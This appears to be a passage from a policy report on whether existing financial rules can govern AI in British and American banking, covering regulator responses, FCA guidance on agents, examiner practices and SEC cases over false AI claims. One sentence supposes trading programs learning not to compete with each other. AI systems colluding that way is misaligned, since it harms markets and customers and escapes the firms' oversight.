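Better evidence comes from cases where someone tested the rules. An examiner might find a flaw in an AI system and use an existing rule to make the bank fix it. A court might decide that a rule covers software its drafters did not foresee, as the EU's Court of Justice did with credit scores. Supervisors could also plant faults, for example by sending the same forged payslip to 20 lenders' AI agents and counting how many lenders caught it.

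Little evidence of this kind is public. Most of what is available comes from firms and regulators describing their own arrangements.

### Nine British firms in 2023

*Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024) is one of the few studies to ask firms directly, but it is small and already old. It is based on interviews with one person at each of nine British financial firms between June and August 2023. One asset manager had avoided AI because its existing models were transparent and worked well. Four firms used AI without changing their risk frameworks, and the other four changed theirs.

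The difference was mainly in what the firms used AI for. Three of the four that changed nothing had added AI to investment models they already ran, so they tested it and checked its output in the usual way. "Black box models have been going for 30 years," a developer at one of them said. The fourth had bought a back-office automation tool and had already adjusted its controls for an earlier generation of such software.

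The four firms that adapted had given AI new kinds of work, such as summarizing calls or auditing the financial advice that clients received. All of them reorganized human oversight, improved training and planned for system failures. Some also ran audits more often, or put AI developers and risk specialists on the same team. They built on their old frameworks instead of replacing them, which is roughly what supporters of reuse would predict. But they had no numerical measures for assessing AI risks, a gap that still troubles validators.

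The study is weak evidence. Even if McGee had picked the eight AI-using firms at random and found an adequate framework at all of them, up to 31% of all such firms could still have had an inadequate one, at the 95% confidence level. None of the nine firms in the study was a retail bank or an insurer, nobody interviewed worked in a risk team, and no firm had a high-risk use of AI.

The interviews also predate the spread of AI agents. Every firm was reluctant to use autonomous systems or to let AI output reach clients without a human check. The four firms that had changed nothing expected AI to strain their controls if it became more autonomous or dealt with clients. So the old frameworks worked partly because the firms had avoided the difficult uses of AI.

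### Britain's decision not to write AI rules

Britain is the best test of reuse as a deliberate policy. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers, has long said that it will not introduce rules specific to AI. It relies mainly on the regime for senior managers and on the Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the legal force of the FCA's publications on AI as "No new AI rules. Existing rules apply".

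The House of Commons Treasury Committee spent almost a year examining this policy. It heard from trade bodies for banks, insurers and capital markets firms, among others (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). In January 2026 the committee reported that the authorities were taking a "wait and see" approach and so exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

| What the committee asked for | Response by December 2026 |
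|---|---|
| Practical FCA guidance on AI by the end of the year | Examples of good and poor practice in October, and a page on AI agents in November |
| AI-specific stress tests | Scenario analysis, AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, and simulations of trading agents, but no commitment to a separate AI stress test |
| Designation of the major AI and cloud providers as critical | Four cloud providers designated in July, but no specialist AI developer |

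The Treasury replied that firms must already manage the risks of technology, including AI, under existing rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Deputy Governor Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" label. She pointed to the Bank's model risk principles, a regular survey of firms, roundtables with bankers and insurers, and a consortium studying topics such as reliance on outside model developers.

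This is a lot of activity, but it is mostly research and discussion. The letter gives no example of the Bank requiring a firm to change or withdraw an AI system. There may have been such cases, since supervisors usually keep them confidential, but without published examples outsiders cannot tell whether the Bank's principles changed what any bank did.

According to the letter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, saw no sign in April 2026 that firms had adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the system. But it expected the risks to increase, potentially rapidly. The absence of a systemic accident therefore reflects limited use at least as much as good rules.

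### The Mills Review and the guidance that followed

The FCA also commissioned its outgoing executive director, Sheldon Mills, to review how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) summarize the review, published in July, in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. Mills judged the existing framework a credible foundation but concluded that supervision could not remain firm by firm, because shared dependence on AI creates risks across the system. CMS's *The Mills Review* adds that he expected the framework to come under growing strain as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

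When the review came out, the FCA called its principles-based approach "critical" to keeping pace with change. An FCA executive wrote the review for the FCA's board, so its praise of the framework is less persuasive than its criticism.

According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will leave the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime unchanged but will review its regulatory perimeter within three to six months, or by early January 2027. The review matters because guidance alone cannot close a gap in the perimeter.

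The FCA published its promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on October 19. It gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from supervision, discussions with firms and the regulator's testing schemes. One scheme, AI Live Testing, lets firms test systems in real conditions with the regulator's support. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each and promised an evaluation after roughly a year. The scheme is closer to a real trial of the rules than anything else Britain has done, although firms that volunteer are probably more careful than average.

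LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a reprint of an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that the guidance covers three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples.

Another lawyer, David Rundle of BCLP, complained that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects, and argued that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability (Rundle, 2026). Lawyers earn fees by explaining unclear rules, which may bias his view, but his complaint about the guidance is plausible because an example of one firm's good practice does not set a minimum for the others.

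In November the FCA addressed agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is aimed at technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator warned some agents may need its authorization at launch and others may come under regulation as they evolve. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

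The FCA could say this without new powers because British law already prohibits any company from carrying on a regulated financial activity without authorization. The prohibition depends on the activity, so it applies to a technology company as much as to a bank. No American federal regulator appears to have given the makers of customers' agents a comparable warning. The approach will face a proper test when a large technology company launches such an agent and says it doesn't need authorization.

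### Do firms lack rules or clarity?

British firms mostly say they lack clarity. The Bank and the FCA asked in 2022 how their rules should apply to AI. According to Breeden, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption, but some thought regularly updated guidance or examples of best practice could help. At three roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers supported the existing framework. The discussions also pointed to a need for risk management to develop as firms adopt more complex AI.

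TheCityUK, which lobbies for Britain's financial industry, heard much the same from its members. Its *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* reports that they wanted "targeted clarity" on how existing frameworks apply to particular uses, especially where the supply chain is long and includes unregulated technology companies. Some wanted non-binding examples, while others wanted any clarification to address a clearly defined problem, backed by evidence. Their caution makes sense, because a precise answer gives firms certainty but also gives the regulator a specific standard to enforce.

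These answers come from companies that would pay to comply with new rules, and not from their customers, so it is unsurprising that few asked for such rules. The companies may still be right that the existing rules are unclear, since firms that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to complain that those rules are hard to apply.

A firm may know exactly what the rules require and still be unable to get the facts it needs from its AI supplier. Neither new rules nor clearer ones for financial firms would fully solve this. In the 2024 edition of the Bank and FCA's survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought models from others. The FCA also consulted around 140 firms during 2025. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that firms found it hard to assess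 whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks. The FCA published the findings but added no new expectations.

### What American examiners ask

The United States has arrived at a similar policy with less planning. In May 2025, the Government Accountability Office reported that federal financial regulators oversee AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and examinations.

By June 2026, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks whether an AI system could access or infer data beyond its authorized limits, whether the bank could shut the system down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards, according to PYMNTS, which cited a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. These are sensible questions, and an examiner can check some of the answers by watching the bank switch a system off. But according to the report, the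 purpose was to improve the regulators' own understanding, so examiners were still learning what they had to supervise.

State regulators have put more in writing. Their umbrella group published a playbook in September with questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, Pape reports. Most of those banks are smaller than the ones to which the federal model risk guidance mainly applies, and the OCC's November framework covers only the banks that the OCC supervises. The playbook could matter most, then, where there is least federal material on AI. American banks normally have a full examination every 12 to 18 months, so many have yet to face its questions.

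### The dispute over supervisory criticism

Good questions achieve little if an examiner can't act on the answers. Suppose an examiner finds that the lender's agent keeps such poor logs that nobody could reconstruct a mistaken payment. No money has gone missing, so the examiner would probably have to call this an observation under the test of material financial harm in the OCC and FDIC's August rule, and the bank could ignore it.

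Both sides can find support in the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Defenders of the new limits can argue that a long list of criticisms distracted everyone from the few that mattered. Opponents can answer that examiners had identified serious weaknesses but lacked the will to make the bank fix them, so making it harder to criticize banks makes the problem worse.

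The opponents have the better argument about AI agents. An examiner can estimate how much a bank's bond portfolio would lose if interest rates rose. Nobody has a comparable method for an agent's controls, so it is much harder to show in advance that bad controls will cause material harm.

The limits will also make it harder to judge how well reuse works. If formal criticisms of banks' AI become rare, that could mean controls have improved, or only that examiners are no longer allowed to issue them. Examination findings are confidential in the United States, so the public could not tell which.

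### Cases about false claims

Some of the clearest enforcement under existing law has been against companies that made false claims about AI. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 between them without admitting or denying its findings. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, to choose investments, but it had never built such a system. It acknowledged this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making the claim in some of its marketing. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not back this up.

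In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the authorities, contract workers overseas were doing the job by hand.

The SEC did not need to define AI in any of these cases. It only had to compare each company's claims with what it actually had. It did not have to prove intent against the two advisers, because the law on advisers also covers negligent misstatements. This is an important success for existing rules when investors are eager to put money into anything called AI.

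But the cases provide almost no evidence of whether the rules can control AI that works. Delphia was at fault for claiming to use a system that did not exist, so nobody had to explain the system's decisions, judge whether the firm had tested it enough or decide who was responsible for its mistakes. The Earnest settlement did involve working credit models, but no court tested the allegations. Cases against single firms also cannot show whether the law could deal with two trading programs that learn not to compete with each other, or with a model developer outside the regulatory perimeter.

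### Supervisors' skills and staff

Reusing existing rules is demanding for supervisors because examiners have to decide what a general duty means for a particular AI system, which requires some understanding of how the system works. With a detailed AI rule, they can check whether a firm has met the listed requirements. Many regulators in the Cambridge survey said they lacked skilled staff even for using AI themselves.

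British authorities hope technology will help. Breeden writes that the Bank's supervisors are exploring language models to extract data and search it with questions in ordinary language. The Bank also works with the AI Security Institute, a government body, to understand the risks that advanced agents pose to financial stability. The Mills Review recommended that the FCA build an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model", according to HSF Kramer. Rusu (2026) described the FCA's plans in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* on the day the October guidance appeared. LawFuel reports that the FCA said it was becoming an "agentic regulator".

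These tools may free supervisors from reading thousands of pages of bank documents. Reading them is a different skill from testing a bank's agent, and neither regulator has published results showing that its tools find problems that people miss. A regulator that uses AI agents also faces the same difficulty as banks in checking the agents' work.

In the United States, the number of supervisors is falling. The Federal Reserve announced in October 2025 that it would cut the staff of its supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. Its examiners began asking banks detailed questions about AI in 2026.
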